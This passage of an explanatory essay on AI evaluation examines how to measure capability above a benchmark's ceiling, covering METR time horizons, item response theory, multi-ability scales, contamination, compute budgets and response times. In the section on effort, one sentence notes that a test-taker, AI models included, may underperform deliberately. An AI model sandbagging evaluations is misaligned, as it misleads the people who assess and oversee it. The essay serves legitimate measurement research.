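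The second model does worse on easy tasks and equally well on four-hour ones, but its estimated horizon is more than twice as long. Its extra failures make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls from 70% to 50% over a wider range of task lengths. If the suite had plenty of tasks lasting 20 or 40 hours, their results would constrain the right-hand end of the curve.

A few easy failures have this much influence because maximum likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the curve predicts 99.9% success, one failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, the same as ten failures on tasks where the curve predicted 50%. The fit avoids this penalty by flattening the curve.

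In the one-parameter model, slips on easy items lowered the ability estimate, because the slope was fixed and a failure could only move the whole curve down the scale. METR lets the slope vary, so the same failure can instead raise the 50% point.

Barry tried the obvious remedy, an upper asymptote, by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995. This lowered the horizon surprisingly little, from 12 hours to about 11. Using one slope for all AI models instead of separate slopes lowered it to about 8 hours 20 minutes. The shared slope also predicted best among the alternatives tried when Barry left out whole families of similar tasks. This is a good reason to prefer it, although the test included no tasks longer than 30 hours.

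Barry tried about a dozen curves and fitting methods, including some that assumed no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable choices differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates mostly varied less for models further from the top of the suite.

A related error had already affected METR's published figures. Its software included a penalty on steep slopes, which made the fitted curves too shallow. METR corrected the error in March, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

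### Public tasks and noisy times

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the curve. About 15% of the suite is public, so those tasks could have been in an AI model's training data. Barry found that leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had never completed successfully. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. So the improvement is probably real, but a handful of tasks of one kind account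 for nearly five hours of the estimated horizon.

The human times are also imprecise. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many overestimates, just as a group of students chosen for high test scores includes many who were lucky. Errors in the times also flatten the fitted curve, which tends to raise a strong model's 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon.

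Barry tried two corrections for this. The simpler one capped every task's length at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The other was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". He added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed as the noise grew, and extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave 7 hours 38 minutes, but Barry couldn't rule out a correction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

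Here are the estimates for Opus 4.6 from the main changes:

| Change to METR's analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

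All of these estimates are inside METR's 95% interval, which is some reassurance about the interval but is little evidence for the central figure. Every change in the table lowers the estimate, but one correction outside the table raises it. Without that correction, I'd treat 12 hours as closer to the top of the plausible range than the middle.

METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. People who give up or fail would probably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

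In the same analysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because multiplying every task's length by the same number multiplies every model's horizon by that number, which doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

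### When difficulty doesn't follow a straight line

METR's formula also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Going from a three-minute task to a 30-minute task should then be as big a step for an AI model as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Barry listed separating difficulty from human time as an improvement he hadn't yet made. Nguyen and Fithian did it in October 2026, using results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks.

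Their version is a fuller explanatory model:

b = f(log t) + family effect + error

The function f is a flexible curve that can only stay level or rise. The family effect allows a whole group of similar tasks to be unusually easy or hard, and the error term lets individual tasks differ from others of the same length. The model also allows for the tendency of an AI model's repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. METR's formula implies that about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%.

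Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises almost in a straight line with task length over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. For families of tasks left out of the fit, their curved model predicted results better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 of their measures. The advantage came mostly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the curve and the straight line gave nearly the same results.

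This is good evidence that human time predicts difficulty on software tasks, within the range METR has tested. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond 30 hours. A month-long project might be harder than its length suggests because one early mistake can spoil all the later work. It might also be easier if it consists largely of routine work.

Suppose a model completes half of all 30-hour tasks, and its successor is one logit more able. The successor's horizon depends on how quickly difficulty rises beyond 30 hours. In this table, the middle row continues the slope of 0.6 from Opus 4.6:

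| Logits of difficulty per unit of ln t beyond 30 hours | Successor's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69 hours |
| 0.6 | 159 hours |
| 0.3 | 841 hours |

All three possibilities fit the results on shorter tasks equally well. The successor's gain in ability is the same in each, and only the conversion of that gain into hours differs.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability without converting it into hours. After they rescaled the abilities to match METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's, and closer to them than their own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of AI progress even where its labels in hours are somewhat wrong. Epoch AI's index avoids the conversion, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes its units harder to interpret.

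### METR's longer tasks

METR released new results on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the new suite includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the old one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so longer tasks haven't ended the problem.

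*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, well above the 16 at which the old suite became unreliable. Unless the new suite's ceiling is at least near 40 hours, the figure is an extrapolation. Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models would go from 40 hours to 160 in just over seven months, so METR would soon need month-long tasks, which are difficult to time people on.

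The new suite also has tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models could still improve a lot on these tasks, but a task's length may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans has been a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 40-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore little help in predicting whether a model can do a 40-hour task in law or management.

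### Rating what a task demands

Testers can also use several features instead of one. ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, covering demands such as logical reasoning, subject knowledge and attention. Each level of each scale has a written description. A language model does the rating, so testers can cheaply rate thousands of questions from existing benchmarks.

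The ratings give each AI model a profile of abilities, one for each scale. The model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike a time horizon, the ratings can distinguish between two tasks that each take a person four hours but differ greatly in how much reasoning or specialist knowledge they need. Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether models would succeed on new questions. Their predictions were better than those of methods that worked directly from the questions' text, particularly on unfamiliar benchmarks.

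These predictions are evidence that the levels are meaningful where the benchmarks have enough questions, but they are much weaker evidence about the top of the scales. To check the top level on a reasoning scale, a tester would need many questions that were rated 5 for reasoning but made only modest demands on everything else. The tester would also need AI models that solved some of these questions and failed others. The tester could then see whether moving from level 4 to level 5 lowers the odds of success by about as much as moving from 3 to 4.

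Even with that check, the highest level is open-ended, because it includes everything more demanding than its description. A difficult competition problem and a famous unsolved conjecture could both get a 5 for reasoning. The conjecture would at least get a higher value if difficulty were measured in human time, though nobody knows what that value is. A tester could write descriptions for levels 6 and 7, and a language model could probably apply them consistently, but consistent ratings wouldn't establish how much harder a level-7 task is than a level-5 one. Measuring that difference would require models that sometimes succeed at each level.

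## What must hold for a distance above the ceiling to mean something

The claim that an AI model is two logits above the hardest item on a benchmark sounds like a measurement of height. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on AI evaluation, describes any such number as a claim about something that nobody can observe directly. For the number to work as a distance, at least five things have to be true:

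1. One ability drives the answers to all the items.
2. Items keep their order of difficulty between people and AI models, and between older and newer AI models.
3. Equal distances on the scale mean equal differences in ability.
4. Enough varied test-takers have tried the items to show how difficult they are.
5. The score reflects ability, and not memorised answers, the computing budget or a lack of effort.

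No current scale fully meets all five conditions. A tester who only wants to know whether a model is above the ceiling, or ranks above another model, doesn't need all of them.

### One ability or several

Suppose a test requires two skills, recall and reasoning. Test-taker A is at 6 logits on both, while test-taker B is at 9 on recall and 5 on reasoning. A test that weights the skills equally puts B at 7, one logit ahead of A. If reasoning counts for 90%, B is at 5.4, 0.6 logits behind A. Both tests are accurate, but the distance between A and B depends on how each test weights the skills.

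Most people get nearly everything right on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on science benchmarks like GPQA. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. A scale that assumes a single ability can't produce both orders of difficulty.

An extension of Epoch AI's index, posted in September 2026, therefore gives every test-taker four abilities. It includes nine groups of people alongside the AI models, from average adults to committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark is:

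score = g + (1 − g) × σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the original index, g is the score from pure guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and θ₁ to θ₄ are the four abilities. The weights, λ, set how much each ability counts on that benchmark. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The last column gives the result from most of their runs:

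| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but the leading models haven't taken these tests |

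The version with four abilities predicted scores left out of the fit far better than the version with one. This is good evidence that one ability isn't enough to explain the scores when the test-takers include people.

Estimating four abilities is difficult, though, because the average test-taker has only about six scores. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score. At first, repeated runs on the same data produced two different sets of abilities, and they converged on one only after the researchers added two assumptions. The first fixed the order of certain groups of people, so that an expert, for example, had to be at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. The second nudged each AI model's estimated abilities above those of its predecessor in the same family. Both are reasonable, but the second builds in some of the progress that the scale is supposed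 to measure.

Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people an average of 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence than the other six did. In those four runs, the best AI models are below the average adult in fluid intelligence. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the data whether AI has passed the average person at abstract puzzles.

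The bottom row of the table shows how saturation affects such a scale. The leading models haven't taken the older tests, so their positions on that ability come from the assumption about families, and the apparent human lead there means very little.

A single ability explains results much better when the test-takers are all AI models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fits one ability to AI models' results on 40 benchmarks and similar measures. The correlation between the actual and fitted results has a median of 0.88 and a minimum of 0.70, so the single ability accounts for about 77% of the variation on a typical benchmark and 49% on the worst. This is strong evidence for summarising the models released so far with one number, but weaker evidence that a distance above the ceiling means something, because a developer could improve one skill well beyond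 the range in which the skills have risen together.

If one ability isn't enough to explain the scores, full marks on a test still show that a model is above that test's ceiling, but a ranking of models holds only for tests with a similar mix of skills. A single distance above the ceiling no longer has a clear meaning, although a tester with enough data could estimate a separate distance for each skill.

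### Items that are easy for people and hard for AI

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out what counts as winning. When ARC Prize (2026) released it in March 2026, it reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the leading AI models. These scores aren't directly comparable. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people beat every game, but an average person might not beat them all. The AI score also depends on how efficiently a model plays. Still, the games were clearly much easier for people than for AI models at the time.

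An item shows differential item functioning if it is easier for people than for AI models that do equally well on the other items. A large gap like this isn't enough to establish that, since the people might have been more able overall.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, ran this test on a 22-question chemistry exam for high school students and a 40-question university entrance exam. They compared 931 students on the first and more than 4,800 applicants on the second with six chatbots, which each took both exams 20 times. For each question they fitted this equation:

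ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

R is the number of other questions the test-taker got right, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, people and chatbots with the same R are equally likely to answer correctly. If β₂ isn't zero, the question favours one group, and β₃ shows whether the advantage changes with ability.

The method flagged ten questions on each exam. As a check, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people 50 times. This produced no false alarms on the entrance exam. On the chemistry exam the method was unreliable for three questions, including one of the ten it had flagged. Here are four of the other nine:

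| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 7, reading diagrams of particles in solution | 97% | 67% |
| 14, a calculation from gas volume to mass | 83% | 46% |
| 16, tracking a solution's concentration | 43% | 92% |
| 17, conservation of matter | 48% | 98% |

The students averaged 71% on the whole exam and the chatbots 76%. If we delete the four flagged questions that favour chatbots, the students lead by about 3 points. If we delete the six that favour students, the chatbots lead by about 20. Which group leads therefore depends on which questions the exam includes.

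Across all 22 questions, the two groups' success rates have a rank correlation of only 0.04. On the SAT, item difficulties for gifted 12-year-olds and high school students correlated at 0.95. The 0.04 is a rough estimate, because 20 runs of one chatbot are not equivalent to 20 different test-takers. Zeinfeld and colleagues also note that the newer chatbots may have seen the questions in training. Other evidence suggests that the true relationship is positive but weak. *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.34 between people's ratings of how hard mathematics problems are and difficulties estimated from 35 language models.

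Getting the order roughly right isn't enough to measure a distance either. Some researchers have tried replacing students with language models when calibrating school tests. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a case in which the estimated difficulties had a typical error of 1.90, although the true ones ranged from −2 to 2. If the true difficulties were spread evenly over that range, guessing zero for every item would have given an error of about 1.15.

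*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also found differences within AI, comparing how difficult the same questions were for language models in English and in other languages. On average, difficulty differed significantly from English for 48% of the items in the mathematics benchmark MGSM and 32% of those in MMLU. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits, respectively. These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so random errors inflate them, but they are still large compared with most gaps between rival models.

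A new generation of AI models can also change item difficulties. Suppose the older models can't run code and nearly always fail to multiply long numbers, so those items get a difficulty of 5 logits. A new model that can run code gets them all right. On the old scale, its ability looks far above 5 logits, even if it is no better at anything else. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, warns that newer and more capable models may show different patterns of answers from the models used to choose the items.

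Difficulty doesn't always rise where test designers expect it to. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that a vocabulary test stayed about equally easy for AI models as its words became rarer. Adding even rarer words would raise the test's ceiling for people but perhaps not for AI.

Some of these problems disappear if the scale includes only AI models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked language models to judge how hard questions are for students, and found that the models agreed with each other more than with the students' actual results. If the same questions also tend to be hard for different AI models, one model can fairly be measured against another. The problems return when someone labels a point on that scale "expert level", because the label compares AI models with people.

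When the order of item difficulty differs between people and AI models, full marks still show that a model is above the test's ceiling for AI, but not that it is more able than people who scored lower on a different set of items. The distance between a person and an AI model is the first comparison to lose its meaning. Two AI models that took the same test can usually still be ranked if the differences affect both equally.

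### Whether a logit is always the same size

Psychologists have long argued about whether test scales have equal intervals. They disagree, for example, about whether a pupil whose ability rises from 0 to 1 logit one year and from 1 to 2 the next learned the same amount each year. Joel Michell, a critic of psychometrics, objects that psychologists assume abilities are quantities, like length, without testing whether they are.

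Supporters of the Rasch model reply, with good reason, that if the model fits, each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. To get this property, test developers have to choose items with equal discrimination, and the result describes the odds of answering those items correctly. It doesn't establish that equal steps in the odds are equal steps in mathematical ability.

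We can see the problem by rewriting the model. Replace each ability θ with u = exp(θ) and each difficulty b with v = exp(b). The one-parameter formula becomes:

P = u / (u + v)

This version predicts exactly the same answers as the original, so no set of answers can favour either. But suppose a developer releases five models, each one logit better than the last:

| Release | Ability in logits, θ | Gain | Ability as u = exp(θ) | Gain |
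|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 1.0 | |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 20.1 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 54.6 | 34.5 |

Progress is steady in logits but accelerates sharply in u. If u had instead risen in equal steps from 1 to 5, the logits would have been 0, 0.69, 1.10, 1.39 and 1.61, and progress in logits would have slowed down.

The same choice affects METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the gains before it. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from one minute to 293. The logarithmic scale seems much closer to what most people mean by progress, but that is a judgement about what "ability" means, which METR's data can't confirm.

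One critic of AI progress charts concludes that AI capability has no good vertical axis. Every chart plots something related to capability, such as benchmark scores or task lengths, and the relationship can be nonlinear in ways nobody knows. For example, a chess program that never loses to a person has infinite odds of winning, but few players would call it infinitely better at chess. The vertical scales used in schools have a similar problem. Pupils' scores may spread out or bunch together as they get older, depending on the scaling method.

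The critic applies this to an apparent acceleration in 2024 in both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons. The acceleration may be real, since reasoning models arrived that year, but the tests were also changing. Suppose AI models improve every year by 1 unit in recall and 2 in reasoning. If recall makes up 80% of the older tests and 20% of the newer ones, measured progress rises from 1.2 units a year to 1.8 when the newer tests replace the older ones, although neither skill has sped up. Benchmarks released since 2024 concentrate more on mathematics, coding and reasoning, and in the critic's analysis they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite also switches from very short software actions to longer tasks at roughly the level where its acceleration begins. The two charts may therefore share a distortion, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence that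 progress sped up.

A change in the tests is a plausible explanation for the kink in the chart, but the acceleration could still be real. Anyone can remove a kink by stretching the scale at that point, so they need a reason to stretch it there and nowhere else. A change in the tests justifies this only if it is large enough to account for the kink.

A scale with unequal intervals can still show that a model is above the ceiling or above another model, because rescaling that keeps the order doesn't change either result. Such rescaling also preserves some comparisons of distance. If C is above B and B is above A, C remains further from A than B is. The odds ratio between two test-takers also stays the same, as long as we read it as a statement about their answers.

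### Enough test-takers to calibrate the items

An item's difficulty is an estimate, and its precision depends on who has tried it. This table gives the standard error of the estimate, in logits, for AI models whose abilities we already know and which are spread evenly from −3 to 3:

| Item | 12 models | 200 models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0, in the middle of the models | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Difficulty 5, two logits above the best model | 1.91 | 0.50 |

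The harder item is the one that would measure a new model above the old ceiling. But with 12 models, there is a 73% chance that none solves it, which would make its estimated difficulty infinite.

Adding more questions doesn't fix this. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that more questions made the estimates of models' abilities more accurate but did little for the estimates of the questions' properties, which improved with more models. AI benchmarks tend to have thousands of questions and few models, while school tests tend to have few questions and many students.

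Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied this mismatch with simulated data. They took realistic items and abilities from six benchmarks, generated answers under three common versions of IRT, and checked how well four methods recovered the true values. Two of the methods are standard. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of ability, and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values. The other two were variational inference, which is a faster approximation, and the neural network from the audit by Zhou and colleagues.

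Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the standard methods sometimes couldn't handle large benchmarks. The methods that could gave unreliable results for individual items, and even for the ranking of models, when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. AI evaluations often have both problems, since a few leading models tend to be close in ability, with many weaker ones below them.

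The neural network also originally gave no measure of uncertainty for its estimates. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds one and notes that it matters most for items on which nearly all models get the same result. Those include the hardest items on a benchmark, which nearly every model fails.

A fit can preserve a ranking while getting the distances badly wrong. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted both the one-parameter and two-parameter models to results from 15 language models. The one-parameter fit kept the original ranking exactly. The two-parameter fit did not converge and gave abilities from −15.9 to 11.1. On an item of average discrimination, that range would give the best language model about 70 million times the worst one's odds of success. Yet the ranking correlated at 0.986 with the original.

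The same paper cites a traditional minimum of 200 test-takers for the two-parameter model, and *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that even 100 people are typically too few for IRT. AI researchers can partly make up for having too few models by asking each one the same question many times and using its success rate, which carries more information than a single right or wrong answer. But even a thousand answers from one model show only how hard the item is for that model.

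Choosing the models carefully helps more. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranked models by overall capability, divided the ranking into equal intervals and took one model from each, plus a few extra from the top and bottom. Its checks suggested that 12 models chosen this way gave stable difficulty estimates. This is encouraging for items within the models' range, but stable estimates can still be inaccurate, and the extra models at the top were still no more capable than the best one available.

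Many current items are no longer useful for calibrating the leading models. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when a company replaces one AI model with another, gave three models 30 items from each of 11 benchmarks, ten times each. On GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, only 7% to 27% of the items had a success rate between 10% and 90% for at least one model.

Tests of AI agents have the largest gaps in their data, because each result is for one combination of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), most of these combinations have no results, and many others have only one. With so few results, a tester may not be able to tell a hard task from a poor scaffold.

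Poor calibration does the least harm when every model has taken the same items. A tester can then compare their scores directly to see which are at the ceiling and which rank higher, although the distance above the ceiling still depends on the calibration. If the models took different items, as in an adaptive test, the ranking depends on the calibration too.

### Memorised answers

A language model may have read a benchmark's answers during training, which testers call contamination. Truong, Goodman and colleagues point out in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (2026) that benchmark scores mix ability with memory of the items.

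The size of the error depends on how much the model has memorised. Suppose it has memorised a share m of the items and would get a share p of them right by ability alone. If the memorised items are typical of the test, its score is m + (1 − m)p, and memory has multiplied its odds of success by:

1 + m / ((1 − m)p)

A model that has memorised half the items and can solve 80% of the rest will score 90%. If the items all have difficulty 0, its estimated ability is ln 9, or 2.20 logits, instead of the ln 4, or 1.39, it would be without memorisation. For a model that would score nearly 100% without memorising any items, memorising half of them raises the estimate by about 0.7 logits, and memorising 90% raises it by about 2.3.

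Memorisation is a bigger problem for the lower bound from a perfect score. Full marks on 100 items of difficulty 0 normally imply an ability of at least 3.49 logits. If the model had memorised 90 of them, only the other ten would measure its ability, and the bound would fall to 1.05 logits.

A model that solves very hard items but fails much easier ones on the same subject may have seen the hard ones before, or it may have an unusual mix of skills. Person-fit statistics measure how unusual a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used them to help audit safety benchmarks. These statistics work less well near the ceiling, because a model that gets everything right has no pattern to examine.

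Faulty scoring can also hide ability. Truong, Goodman and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K have faults, including one where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". They say that removing these items raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 80.9% to 94.6% and moved it from ninth of 11 models to second. Removal alone can't produce those figures. Even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every faulty item, its score would have risen to at most 88.7%, which would put it seventh. Scoring faults can still hide ability, but this example probably exaggerates how much.

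Memorised answers are a more serious problem than most of the others because they can undermine all three conclusions. A model that has memorised answers might get full marks even though its ability isn't above the ceiling, or outscore a more able model that wasn't trained on the test.

### Computing budget and effort

An AI model's score also depends on how much computing a tester lets it use. It can reason for longer before answering, or try a task several times. Suppose it makes ten independent attempts and a checker can recognise a correct one:

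| Success in one attempt | Success in ten attempts | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 65% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 6.9 |

The same budget adds about 2 logits on a hard task and about 7 on an easier one. If the model fails a task for the same reason every time, ten attempts are no better than one. We therefore can't correct for a larger budget by subtracting a fixed number of logits from every score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* cautions that difficulties estimated under one set of conditions may not transfer to another.

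The September extension of Epoch AI's index treats each effort setting of an AI model as a separate test-taker, whereas Epoch AI publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark. Separate values are better for comparing models on a given budget. Using the best scores gets closer to what a model can do without a budget limit, but only if testers tried hard enough with each model. A statement like "two logits above the benchmark" means little without the budget, just as an exam result means little without the time limit.

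People do worse when they don't try, and they often don't try on tests that don't affect their grades. An AI model, too, may stop early or give a short answer to a question it could have worked out. A test-taker may also underperform deliberately, in which case the score is at best a lower bound on ability.

Low effort and small budgets usually lower a score, so a model that gets everything right despite them is still above the ceiling. But differences in effort or budget can easily reverse a ranking, for example if one model had ten attempts and the other had one. Giving both models the same budget makes the ranking fair for that budget, though a larger budget may widen, narrow or reverse the gap.

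## Evidence beyond right and wrong answers

Besides counting correct answers, a tester can record how long each answer took, how the test-taker reached it, or who did better in a direct contest. Any of these can distinguish between test-takers with perfect scores, but inferring a difference in ability from them requires further assumptions.

### Response times

Suppose A and B each answer 25 questions correctly, but A typically takes a minute per question and B takes half a minute. Whether B's speed means B is probably more able depends on how speed and ability are correlated in people like them.

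The usual way of using such data comes from van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*. It combines an ordinary IRT model of the answers with a formula for the time, T, that each answer takes:

ln T = β − τ + ε

Here β is how much time the item demands, τ is the test-taker's speed and ε is a random error. Across the population, ability and speed follow a joint normal distribution. The expected ability of someone with speed τ is then:

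E(θ | τ) = μ_θ + (σ_θτ / σ_τ²)(τ − μ_τ)

The two μ's are the population averages, σ_θτ is the covariance of ability and speed, and σ_τ² is the variance of speed. If ability and speed are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the times provide no information about ability.

Suppose that abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 2 logits, that τ has a standard deviation of 0.4, and that the average person takes 42 seconds. With a correlation of 0.5 between ability and speed, and 25 items of difficulty 0, the most probable abilities are 2.93 for A and 3.37 for B. With a correlation of −0.5, the two estimates swap places. A tester has to estimate the correlation from people whose scores differ, and then assume that it holds above the ceiling.

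It isn't obvious whether abler people work faster or slower. Anyone can gain accuracy by slowing down, but the most accurate people may still be the fastest. Van der Linden points out that both can be true, because the first is about one person's choices and the second is about differences between people. Raw times can also mislead. In one adaptive test, ability and speed were uncorrelated, yet abler people took longer because the algorithm gave them harder, more time-consuming items.

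The link between speed and ability also depends on item difficulty, as Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) found in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*. In *An IRT–Multiple Indicators Multiple Causes (MIMIC) Approach*, slow respondents were less able than fast ones on easy items but did better on hard items. In *Faster ≠ Smarter*, children took longest over tasks that matched their ability, although the effects were small. Perfect scorers find the items easy, so quick answers should be a sign of higher ability among them. But nobody can answer faster than they can read the question, which limits how much ability speed can measure.

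Some perfect scorers are slow because they check their work. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* quotes Thurstone's definition of ability as the difficulty at which a person has an even chance of success "in infinite time". By that definition, speed is only indirect evidence of ability.

A tester can reduce the ambiguity by telling people how speed affects their score. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (Majumdar and Bhaktha, 2026) describes a rule by Maris and van der Maas that adds the time remaining to the score for a correct answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. With a limit of 60 seconds, a correct answer after 20 seconds earns 40 points and a wrong one loses 40. The rule discourages both slow answers and wild guesses, but the score deliberately mixes speed with accuracy.

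Willoughby, Camerota and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging item-level accuracy and reaction time to address ceiling effects*, used response times to remove the ceiling from preschool children's scores on two tests in Nairobi. The tests measured inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response. In one, a child who hears a dog bark has to touch the picture of the cat. Between 21% and 41% of the children got everything right, depending on the test and the date. Willoughby and colleagues combined accuracy with response times, and adjusted for each child's general speed using a separate bubble-popping task.

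In Nairobi, children who answered more slowly tended to have better control, probably because a child who pauses is less likely to touch the wrong animal, so a simple bonus for speed could have favored the wrong children. The NIH Toolbox, a widely used set of tests, combines speed with accuracy once a child gets 80% of the items right. Almost any continuous measurement will break ties between perfect scorers, so removing the ceiling doesn't show that the new scores rank them correctly.

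For a language model, the nearest equivalent to response time is the length of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied van der Linden's approach to more than 80 open models on four mathematics benchmarks. More able models wrote longer chains of thought, especially on the harder benchmarks. Length still distinguished between models on some items that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. Including length cut the average error in predicting answers to unseen questions from 0.269 to 0.183.

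Length also changed the rankings. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, one Qwen model solved 15 and another solved 14 but wrote about 15% more. The combined estimate ranked the second model higher. That may be right if length is a reliable sign of ability, but when ratings count length, a developer could raise a model's rating by making it wordier, and a new model that reasons more concisely would look worse than it is. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models write at length and still get the answer wrong.

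### Partial credit

Some items award points for part of an answer. *Improving the Precision of Ability Estimates Using Time-On-Task Variables*, which studied a mathematics test from the international PISA survey, used Samejima's graded response model for them. The probability of scoring at least k points is:

P(X ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Each number of points, k, has its own difficulty, b_k. The probability of scoring exactly k points is the probability of scoring at least k minus the probability of scoring at least k + 1.

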